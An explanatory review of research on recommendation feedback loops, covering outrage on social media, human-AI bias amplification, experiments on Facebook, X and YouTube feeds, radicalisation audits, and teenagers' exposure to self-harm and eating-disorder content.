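People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Familiar claims also tend to seem truer. Models in which users' tastes shift towards whatever the system shows rely on something like these effects. Habits form when someone repeats an action in the same situation and usually gets something pleasant from it. The situation itself then starts to trigger the action, so a user may open the app whenever she sits down on the sofa. A habit can outlast the enjoyment that created it, so more viewing is weak evidence that someone's opinions have changed.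 Social rewards such as likes and shares mainly affect what people post, by encouraging them to post more of the same.

The most direct evidence from social media is for social reward. *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and found that people who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. To count as outrage, a tweet had to call for someone to be blamed or punished, among other things. According to Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, the tweets concerned events likely to anger both sides, such as Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearing.

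Records like these can't rule out that some outside event made users angrier and their tweets more popular at the same time. So the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people, who chose more outraged posts over time as they received feedback on their choices. People also learn by copying the tone of those around them. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports that likes and shares affected people with politically moderate networks particularly strongly, perhaps because people surrounded by angry posts already know which posts will be popular.

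The likes come from other people, but the ranking affects how many people see a post. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier analysis of Twitter debates, which found that each word with both moral and emotional meaning raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. If these increases multiply, three such words would raise expected retweets by about 73%. A ranking that favours posts people are likely to share would give the angry post a larger audience and its writer more encouragement. This last step is an inference, because Brady and colleagues measured the effect of feedback, not ranking. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out that the findings concern behaviour and that the neural explanation often given in popular accounts, that likes work by stimulating the brain's reward system, is still hypothetical.

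People can express more outrage online without feeling more of it. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a message, and asked others to judge the same message. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. Likes may therefore teach people to write with more outrage without changing their views much, while their readers come to believe that the other side is angrier than it is.

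### Learning a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested in the laboratory whether people and software can make each other more biased. First, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new sets as "sad", although these were also evenly divided.

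Finally, 50 new people judged faces alone, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time, and then worked through 300 sets with the network. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Even the initial answers became more biased, going from 50.7% "sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. The average was 56.3%, a large shift by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.84, or 0.84 standard deviations).

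When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. A group that had studied the first group's answers said "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then worked with that group's answers and said "sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% before (d = 0.10, not significant). They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people working with the network.

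The network's stronger bias and people's greater trust in a machine both contributed to the shift towards "sad" answers. People who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person ended up answering "sad" 55.3% of the time. Those who saw human answers labelled as AI ended up at 54.6%.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", the faces give no clue, and the most accurate strategy is to answer "sad" every time. The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on labels like these, but when they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Clicks are noisy too. If a recommender's only data is that a user finishes 53% of dieting clips and 47% of running clips, it gets the most finished clips by showing only dieting clips.

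However, the researchers did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so we can't tell whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. The task also had right answers, and it is sensible to learn from a machine that seems more accurate than you. In another task, where people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points in 30 trials. In a follow-up, people who spent longer with it overestimated by about 5 points, a fifth of its bias.

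A test with the image generator Stable Diffusion is closer to a feed, because people only looked at what the software produced. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before and after seeing some of these pictures, people picked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They picked the white man about 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and more often afterwards. There was no such increase after people saw abstract patterns instead.

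### Three months without Facebook's ranking

Field experiments on real feeds have given less dramatic results. In the 2020 test mentioned earlier, some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months and spent less time on the platforms. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to find out whether the change also affected users' attitudes during the US election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

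None of this significantly changed their positions on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters). Two related experiments from the same collaboration reduced posts from like-minded sources and reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

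A chronological feed changes many things at once, though, and some of the effects may cancel out. An increase in untrustworthy content might make people more hostile, while a decrease in uncivil language makes them less so. The experiment is good evidence that removing the ranking for three months did not depolarise people on average, but weaker evidence that nothing in the feed affected them.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

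In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments, with 8,883 recruits in total, that changed only the slant of recommendations. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video, then chose up to four more. After each video, a "slanted" system offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while a "balanced" system offered two from each. Participants answered policy questions a week before and immediately after the session, which lasted 23 minutes on average.

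Under the slanted system, the share of liberal videos people chose fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives and rose by 6 among liberals. This does not show that people's clicking habits changed, because random clicking alone would produce a difference of about 12 points. Suppose someone starts with a liberal video and clicks at random. Under the slanted system, the chance of picking a liberal video is 75% at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, because each choice affects the next set of options. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system.

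Participants' attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the studies could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the effects of the slanted system were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The fourth experiment gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions, although almost 90% said they had learned something from the videos.

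Liu and colleagues defend the short exposure by comparing it with other persuasion experiments published in the same journal, where the median exposure was 101 seconds. But the difference in what the two groups watched matters more than the length of the session. Over four choices, a 12-point change is about half a video, and a 6-point change is about a quarter. A difference that small is unlikely to have changed many minds about gun control. The fourth experiment is a stronger test of escalation, but its participants could not choose what to watch. None of the four experiments personalised recommendations to participants' viewing histories.

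### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Researchers normally need a platform's cooperation to change a real feed, and they rarely get it, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues worked without it by having participants install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they opened them. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as opposition to cooperating with the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

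The study had 1,256 participants and took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds of the treated groups for seven days. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91% compared with the control group. The other added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, raising exposure by 23%.

In an experiment on the platform X, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). When asked questions inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger, out of 100, and the second about 5 points more. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey, but the change in warmth remained a day after the experiment.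 Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. This makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the national trend has lasted for years and the researchers measured this shift after a day. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero. Still, the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as expected. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in 2025, also found no detectable difference in the effects between the parties.

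The experiment is good evidence for one link in the loop, that what people see affects how they feel about others. It gives less support for the link from users back to the recommender. Likes, reshares and time on X did not change significantly, so users' behaviour gave the algorithm little new to learn from. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

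### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active X users in the US. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had it off, and off for people who had it on.

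The table shows effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their original feed. In the attitude rows, positive numbers mean attitudes moved in the direction named.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
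| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the raw figures, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Opinions moved to the right because the algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. An algorithm with a different slant might have had a different effect.

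Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back, even though this comparison had three times as many people and should have detected a smaller effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts afterwards (11.7% followed at least one, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch), especially those of political activists. Users who switched it off followed similar accounts to those who kept it on. If the algorithm had led them to follow an activist, the activist's posts still appeared in their chronological feed.

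The researchers checked this by collecting the posts that participants would see on the chronological feed, whichever feed they had been using. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. Of the field evidence here, this comes closest to showing a complete loop, because recommendations affected whom people followed, and that affected what they would see later, even without the algorithm.

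The study does not prove that the kept accounts caused the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. Only about one in ten of those who began on the algorithmic feed followed any account that the study classed as conservative. Unless the classification missed many such accounts, most people who switched off had no conservative accounts to keep, so something else must explain why the group's opinions did not move back. One possibility is that persuasion lasts, so someone who has come to distrust Ukraine's president may go on distrusting him after the posts stop.

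To begin with, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the other group. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for chronological users, turn it off again, and then remove the accounts they had newly followed from the feeds of a random half of them.

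Their explanation nevertheless fits some earlier evidence. They note that people who left Facebook for an experiment in 2018 became less polarised, whereas those who kept using it without its ranking in 2020 did not. Those who left also stopped seeing posts from accounts they followed. If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, Meta's null result shows that three months without the ranking doesn't undo its past effects, but gives little evidence of whether it had any.

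### What a null result can rule out

Suppose one session with a slanted feed moves someone by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' scale, which is too little for their experiments to detect. If nothing faded, 100 sessions would add up to 0.1, a substantial change. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.01. The effect of a single session is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't show whether small effects build up.

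Longer experiments can miss effects that occurred before they began, because most participants had already used these platforms for years. If a feed has most of its effect in the first few months, three more months with it or three months without it would change little. Averages can hide large effects on a few people here too. If one viewer in a hundred moved by half of the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.5% of the scale. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves creators' incentives unchanged, so it can't measure the effects of creators adapting to the ranking.

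The same results are still strong evidence against fast, large changes in ordinary users. In 2018 the writer Zeynep Tufekci suggested in the New York Times that YouTube might be among the most powerful radicalising tools of the century. If an evening of slanted recommendations typically moved viewers by a tenth of the political scale, Liu and colleagues would easily have detected it. For conservatives in their gun-control study, even the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.04. The experiments that did find changes in opinion found small ones, after one week in Piccardi and colleagues' study and after seven weeks in Gauthier and colleagues'.

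Researchers would need to follow people for years, ideally starting with new users, to detect slow changes in habits and opinions. Randomly giving new accounts a ranked or chronological feed from the first day would show how much people change before they have adapted to either.

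## Do recommendations lead viewers to political extremes?

In the clearest version of the loop, someone watches a mild political video, follows the recommendations and ends up watching white supremacists. Critics accused YouTube of causing this, and researchers have tested the claim more thoroughly than any other about recommenders. Most of their evidence dates from 2019 to 2023, so it partly describes how YouTube used to work.

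### Following the commenters

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 281 political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and "alt-right" channels promoted fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers added 68 ordinary media channels for comparison, collected 72 million comments, and tracked people who had at first commented only on videos from the two milder communities.

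Of the people who commented only on videos from communities milder than the alt-right in 2017, and whom the researchers could find again later, about 12% went on to comment on an alt-right video. That is more than 60,000 people, but only about 5% of the original group of 1.25 million. The rate was less than half as high for people who began with media channels. Roughly 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder communities' videos.

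Comment histories are good evidence of the order in which people joined in publicly, and they cover a decade and more people than a survey could. The comments also seem to have been mostly friendly, since only five of the 900 that the researchers checked criticised the video. But the histories don't show what people watched without commenting, or what led them to a video. The study also tracked movement only towards the alt-right, so it doesn't show how many alt-right commenters later moved to milder channels. Alt-right channels also published little before 2016, so someone who would have liked such videos in 2012 had few to comment on, and would look like a convert in 2017 without having changed their mind.

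The evidence from the recommendations themselves was much weaker. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected them between May and July 2019 without logging in, and simulated a viewer who takes five random steps from an alt-lite channel. The viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through YouTube's channel recommendations. Through video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the simulation ignored recommendations that led outside the channels studied, which were the large majority. The paper acknowledges that personalised recommendations might have differed. So the study did not show that the recommender caused the migration it found.

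### An audience that was already there

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, propose a different explanation, which they call "supply and demand". Their central claim, as quoted in Horta Ribeiro's (2019) reply to an earlier version of the paper, is that "the audience already existed". On this account, some people had long held views that no newspaper or television channel catered for, and they switched to white nationalist videos when YouTube creators began to supply them. Munger and Phillips mock the alternative as the "Zombie Bite" theory, in which the algorithm infects a healthy viewer.

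Under this explanation, YouTube still bears some responsibility, because it hosts the videos and helps creators earn money from them. Feedback also still plays a role. The key mechanism in *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) is audience measurement, which creators could use to adapt to their viewers even if YouTube recommended nothing.

The supply and demand explanation predicts that viewers of extreme channels held sympathetic views before they started watching. Comment histories can't test this prediction, which requires both a survey and a record of what people watched.

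### YouTube changes its recommendations

YouTube changed its system before researchers had such data. In January 2019 it announced that it would begin to recommend less borderline content. In June the company said in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* that the time Americans spent watching such content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube (2019) reported a 70% fall between January and a four-week period that autumn.

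The 70% figure covers only recommendations of videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to, so it doesn't measure what happened to subscribers. In 2022 researchers noted that nobody outside the company had checked these figures against records of people's behaviour. If the figures are roughly right, later studies can't settle whether the early critics were wrong, because those studies examined a different recommender.

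### Subscribers and strangers

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined a survey with browsing records. In the second half of 2020, a browser extension installed by 1,181 American adults logged the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them, typically for about four months. The researchers used experts' lists to class some channels as "extremist", such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and others as "alternative", a milder category that includes Joe Rogan's podcast.

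Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel and 6% anything from an extremist one. To count rabbit holes, the researchers applied four conditions in turn:

1. The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video (7.3% of participants).
2. The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before it (5.4%).
3. The person did not subscribe to that channel (4.7%).
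4. The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type (3.0%).

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended on an extremist channel. The study compares each recommendation with the person's own previous video and subscriptions, and counts it as a push only if it takes them somewhere new.

The survey gives some support to the supply-and-demand explanation. Many participants had answered questions about hostile sexism in 2018, and their answers predicted what they watched two years later. In the statistical model, predicted viewing of alternative videos rises from 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest score to 383 minutes for those with the highest. But Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube could have introduced some of these people to such channels, and increased their resentment, before they answered the questions in 2018.

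Treating subscriptions as a sign of demand creates a similar problem. Suppose someone follows a recommendation to an extremist channel in August, subscribes, and watches 200 more of its videos by December. Under the four conditions, only the first visit counts as a rabbit hole, and the other 200 count as views by a willing subscriber. But a subscription can also result from earlier recommendations. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching on the algorithm led more people to follow conservative accounts.

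For this and other reasons, 3.0% is best read as a lower bound, as the paper presents it. If the same share applied to the roughly 250 million Americans who use YouTube, that would be 7.5 million people in five months, although for many of them the "rabbit hole" may have been a single podcast.

### A hundred thousand artificial viewers

Browsing records reflect both what the platform recommended and what the viewer chose. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers replace real viewers with artificial accounts, assign each account a history, and record what the platform shows it.

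*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers recorded its home page, then let it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times. They scored each video's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on the politicians and pundits followed by people who shared it on Twitter.

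The recommender responded to the political slant of a puppet's viewing history. The first video on the home page was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets, compared with 24.1% for the baseline puppets, which were trained on centrist videos. But following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. Among the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched, the average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 over 20 steps, and on the left it went from −0.75 to −0.79.

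The audit also counted recommendations to channels on lists of "problematic" ones, a broad group ranging from QAnon to the Intellectual Dark Web. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one. The last figure mostly follows from the length of the trail. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2% chance of leading to such a channel, 33% of trails would include one. However, the lists covered fewer of the channels that puppets reached late in the trail, so the true share was probably higher.

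The preprint *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) said that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", based on shifts of 0.05 and 0.06. The published version reports shifts of 0.02 and 0.04 and describes them as too small to matter much for democracy. The preprint's stronger wording still affects the debate because other papers cite it.

Audits disagree about which political side YouTube's recommendations favour, and neither bias is well established. Haroon and colleagues found that the system favoured the right. The top recommendation shown to centrist sock puppets was more often right-leaning than centrist. But *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports on another audit from the same year, in which recommendations led away from the far right faster than from the far left.

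### Bots that start as copies of a person

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) started from real people's viewing histories, because real people don't watch 100 videos with the same political leaning for 30 seconds each and then accept every recommendation. The study selected 125 histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 included far-right news.

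For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order. One bot then watched the person's next 60. The other three each followed a different rule, picking the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar, or a random one from the home page. YouTube had the same viewing history for all four, so any later difference in what they watched came from how the videos were chosen.

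The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person's viewing. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the viewing history. By the paper's estimates, if half of the first 60 videos were far-right and half centrist, the gap for the top-of-sidebar bot would be roughly 0.089, a little more than one standard deviation of the partisanship score. The bots that followed recommendations also showed no sign of moving toward more extreme videos over time.

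In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a centrist person had watched. After about 30 of these videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the bot had earlier watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The home page changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues think the speed made little difference but can't rule out a larger effect.

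### Compared with what?

These studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. For example, a viewer might watch 40% far-right videos, while a bot that copies her history and then follows recommendations gets 20%, and a bot with a centrist history gets 2%. The sock-puppet comparison, 20% against 2%, would show that YouTube recommends more far-right videos to people like her. The counterfactual-bot comparison, 20% against 40%, would show that following recommendations reduces her far-right viewing. If she subscribes to the channels, the browsing study would not count her as having fallen down a rabbit hole.

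All three answers can be correct, but none compares her viewing with what she would watch today if YouTube had never recommended far-right videos to her, which is the comparison that matters most for the loop. Recommendations explain most of her far-right viewing if such videos would have made up 5% of what she watched without them, and none of it if the share would have been 40%.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the person and the bot "preference", which goes too far because YouTube's recommendations also shaped the person's path. If two of the ten videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random gets one a fifth of the time, while a person looking for them can get one every time. The whole difference is then attributed to the person, although the sidebar may have supplied every video. The experiment does show that the recommender on its own would not have taken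 these people as far as they went. This is strong evidence against the idea that autoplay leads passive viewers to extremes, but it is little help in judging the combined effect of a willing viewer and a recommender that offers what they are looking for.

### The amplification paradox

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) try to explain why the algorithm does not drive the consumption of extreme content, even though audits suggested that it favours such content. They argue that the audits' bots, unlike people, accept whatever they are offered.

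They show this with a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each extreme topic is a niche of 75 items that appeal strongly to only a few users. For each user, a collaborative filter finds the ten most similar users and recommends 20 items that those ten consumed. After the system has learned from everyone's choices, new users arrive and behave in one of two ways.

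In the first simulation, simulated users pick at random, as a naive bot would. Wherever they start, they see more and more of the extreme topics. For those who start with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. A likely reason is that a niche has few items, so its fans have many of them in common, and a click or two makes a newcomer look very similar to those fans.

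In the second simulation, users choose in proportion to how much each item appeals to them. Most people pass over the extreme items, the system learns from this, and users who start in the centre rarely see extreme items again. The paper calls a topic "amplified" if people consume more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue according to taste. By this standard, the system never amplifies the extreme topics.

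This is a convincing criticism of blind bots. Stray and colleagues agree that bots which click at random or by fixed rules can greatly overstate how much extreme content a platform recommends. The simulation is less convincing as a way to settle the wider dispute. The paper describes it as similar to an "existence proof", meaning that one simple model with one reasonable set of parameters can produce both findings. Other settings were not tested.

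Tastes in the simulation never change, so exposure can't make extreme items more appealing. Kalimeris and colleagues' model allows for this effect, and in it rare items take over the feeds of susceptible people. The simulation also compares the recommender with a user who can survey all 600 items. Nobody can survey all of YouTube, so someone with a taste for extreme videos might never find them without recommendations.

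There is also less of a paradox now. The paper bases its claim that audits find a drift to extremes partly on the preprint of the 100,000-puppet audit, but the published version of that audit found almost no drift.

The model's extremes are just niche topics, and the paper says that Japanese carpentry might behave the same way. An offline test on real data found something broadly similar. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared the share of items with content warnings, such as gore, in users' own histories and in the lists that several algorithms produced for them. Personalised algorithms amplified these items least and often recommended a smaller share of them than the histories contained. Recommending popular items amplified them most on one dataset, and recommending random items did so on the other. But the test covered only one round of recommendations,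 with no feedback loop, and the baseline was again what people already consumed.

### X and TikTok

X users can switch to a chronological feed, which gives researchers a comparison that the YouTube studies lack. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed favored conservative posts, but nobody measured whether the posts became more extreme from one week to the next, so the finding doesn't show that the feed gradually leads users to extremes.

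TikTok is harder to audit because the next video plays without a click, so a bot has to show interest in some other way. Researchers disagree about whether watching or liking counts for more on TikTok, so a bot that only watches political videos could get a quite different feed from a person who also likes them and follows their creators. Results from YouTube can't substitute for audits of TikTok, because YouTube viewers usually choose from a list, and the amplification paradox depends on people being able to turn down recommendations.

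### The heaviest viewers

In Chen and colleagues' data, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is equivalent to about seven people in the sample of 1,181. For alternative channels, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time, and the typical person in that group spent 29 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 12 minutes for the typical participant. Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for such people in a panel of almost 88,000 and found 144 histories heavy in far-right news, from 90 people. Only 17 of those histories fell into the most extreme group.

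The moderating effect measured with counterfactual bots was largest for these viewers, but the recommendations were moderate only compared with what the viewers chose. In the 2020 browsing records, 54% of the recommendations beside an extremist video led to another extremist or alternative one, so someone who wanted to watch only such videos could easily have found more.

We don't know how most of these people arrived. Some may have come through recommendations before 2019, and others through links. About half of all visits to extremist and alternative videos came from outside YouTube, but that is not much higher than the 41% or so for ordinary channels. We also don't know whether the recommender increases the hours they watch, or keeps drawing back those who try to stop. Tests with bots can't answer this, because a bot has no beliefs that could grow stronger and is never tempted to return.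 The experiments on opinions help little, because they mostly measured averages among ordinary users.

Removing these recommendations for a random half of the heaviest viewers would be informative, but only YouTube could find enough such viewers. Researchers would also have to track what these viewers watched on other sites. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users largely replaced the conspiratorial content they had lost with similar material from other sites, according to research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite.

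## Do feeds draw vulnerable users into self-harm and body-image content?

A teenager who watches clip after clip about hating her body may wish she could stop, whereas most heavy viewers of extremist channels would probably defend their choice of videos. The recommender records watch time in both cases. The teenager may watch longest when she feels worst, so her distress can lead it to recommend more distressing material.

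Suppose an injury stops the runner from training and she starts to worry about her weight. She lingers on clips about thin bodies because they match her fear, the feed shows her more of them, and she feels worse and lingers longer. To put invented numbers on this, let the injury alone keep her distress at 1, and let each unit of distress bring up clips that add *k* units. Her distress then settles where

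distress = 1 + k × distress, which gives distress = 1/(1 − k)

With *k* = 0.2 it settles at 1.25, with *k* = 0.5 at 2, and with *k* = 0.9 at 10. If *k* reaches 1, it never settles. The same kind of feed could therefore barely affect most people but overwhelm a few who are more sensitive to it. The injury started the problem in every case, which is one reason it is hard to say how much a feed contributed to a real person's illness.

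Extremity also matters less here than in politics. One clip about a breakup is harmless and breaks no rule, but hundreds of sad clips in a row may do harm. An audit that checks whether each video is more extreme than the last could miss a feed that is equally bleak throughout. The amplification paradox is also less reassuring here, because it depends on people turning down what they don't want, which someone in distress may find hard.

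### What teenagers report

The largest recent survey is OxWell, which in 2025 asked school students in England about their health and wellbeing. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 32,102 students aged 11 to 18. In the previous month, 34.5% had seen self-harm content online. According to the University of Oxford (2026), two thirds of those students had seen it through algorithmic suggestions in a social media feed, more than by any other route. That is about 23% of all the students surveyed.

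Feeds therefore account for most of the exposure, but students who had searched for the material, whether or not they had also come across it by accident, had more serious psychological and social problems than the others. Searching can also lead the feed to show more of the same. The survey didn't cover whether the feed was responding to students' earlier activity, so it can't show how often this loop occurred.

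Other surveys use different definitions and periods. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide prevention charity, found that 13% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk self-harm content on major platforms in the past week. The figures were 26% for depression content, 10% for eating disorder content and 8% for suicide content. The charity's earlier survey, *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content*, found that 49% of girls had seen any of these kinds of content in a week, about twice the rate for boys.

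Teenagers' experiences also differ by platform. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) describes a survey of 472 American teenagers about 20 services. Instagram tended to have more content that made them feel worse about themselves, and they encountered more such content online than offline. TikTok disrupted their sleep most. They were bullied more often in person than on any one platform.

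### The feeds of people who already feel bad

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared about a million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without them. Those with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting. They also received 4,343% more "toxic" eating disorder videos, or about 44 times as many.

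The last figure is a very large ratio, but it can describe a fairly small part of what the patients saw. If a kind of video is 44 times as common in one feed as in another, it can make up at most about 2% of the second feed, and possibly far less. The 335% increase in dieting videos may matter more day to day, because dieting is a much more common subject and TikTok permits most videos about it.

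Meta found a similar pattern on Instagram. In an internal study that Reuters reported on in October 2025, the company asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app, then examined what they had been shown over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. This broad category included posts that prominently displayed parts of the body or judged body types, as well as posts about disordered eating.

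If all the teenagers saw equal numbers of posts, this material made up 4.7% of posts across the whole sample, but the fifth who felt worst received about 43% of it. Meta's existing filters, which looked for content that broke its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive material the researchers identified.

Both studies show that vulnerable people get different feeds, but neither shows whether the vulnerability or the difference in feeds came first. The feed may have made people feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have watched more of this content, which led the feed to recommend more of it. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation. In a feedback loop, both would happen, and a single comparison between two groups can't show how much each contributes. To measure that, researchers would need to follow teenagers from before the problem began, recording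 both their feeds and their moods.

Some of this content reaches people who have shown no interest in it. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes internal documents showing that TikTok knew its beauty filters could harm young users, and that its feed favoured attractive people. A teenager with no worries about her looks would still see a disproportionate number of attractive people, which might lead her to start worrying.

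### Accounts posing as 13-year-old boys

Test accounts can show how a recommender responds to signs of distress without putting a real teenager at risk. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. It programmed one of them to engage with posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos in that account's feed were about sad subjects.

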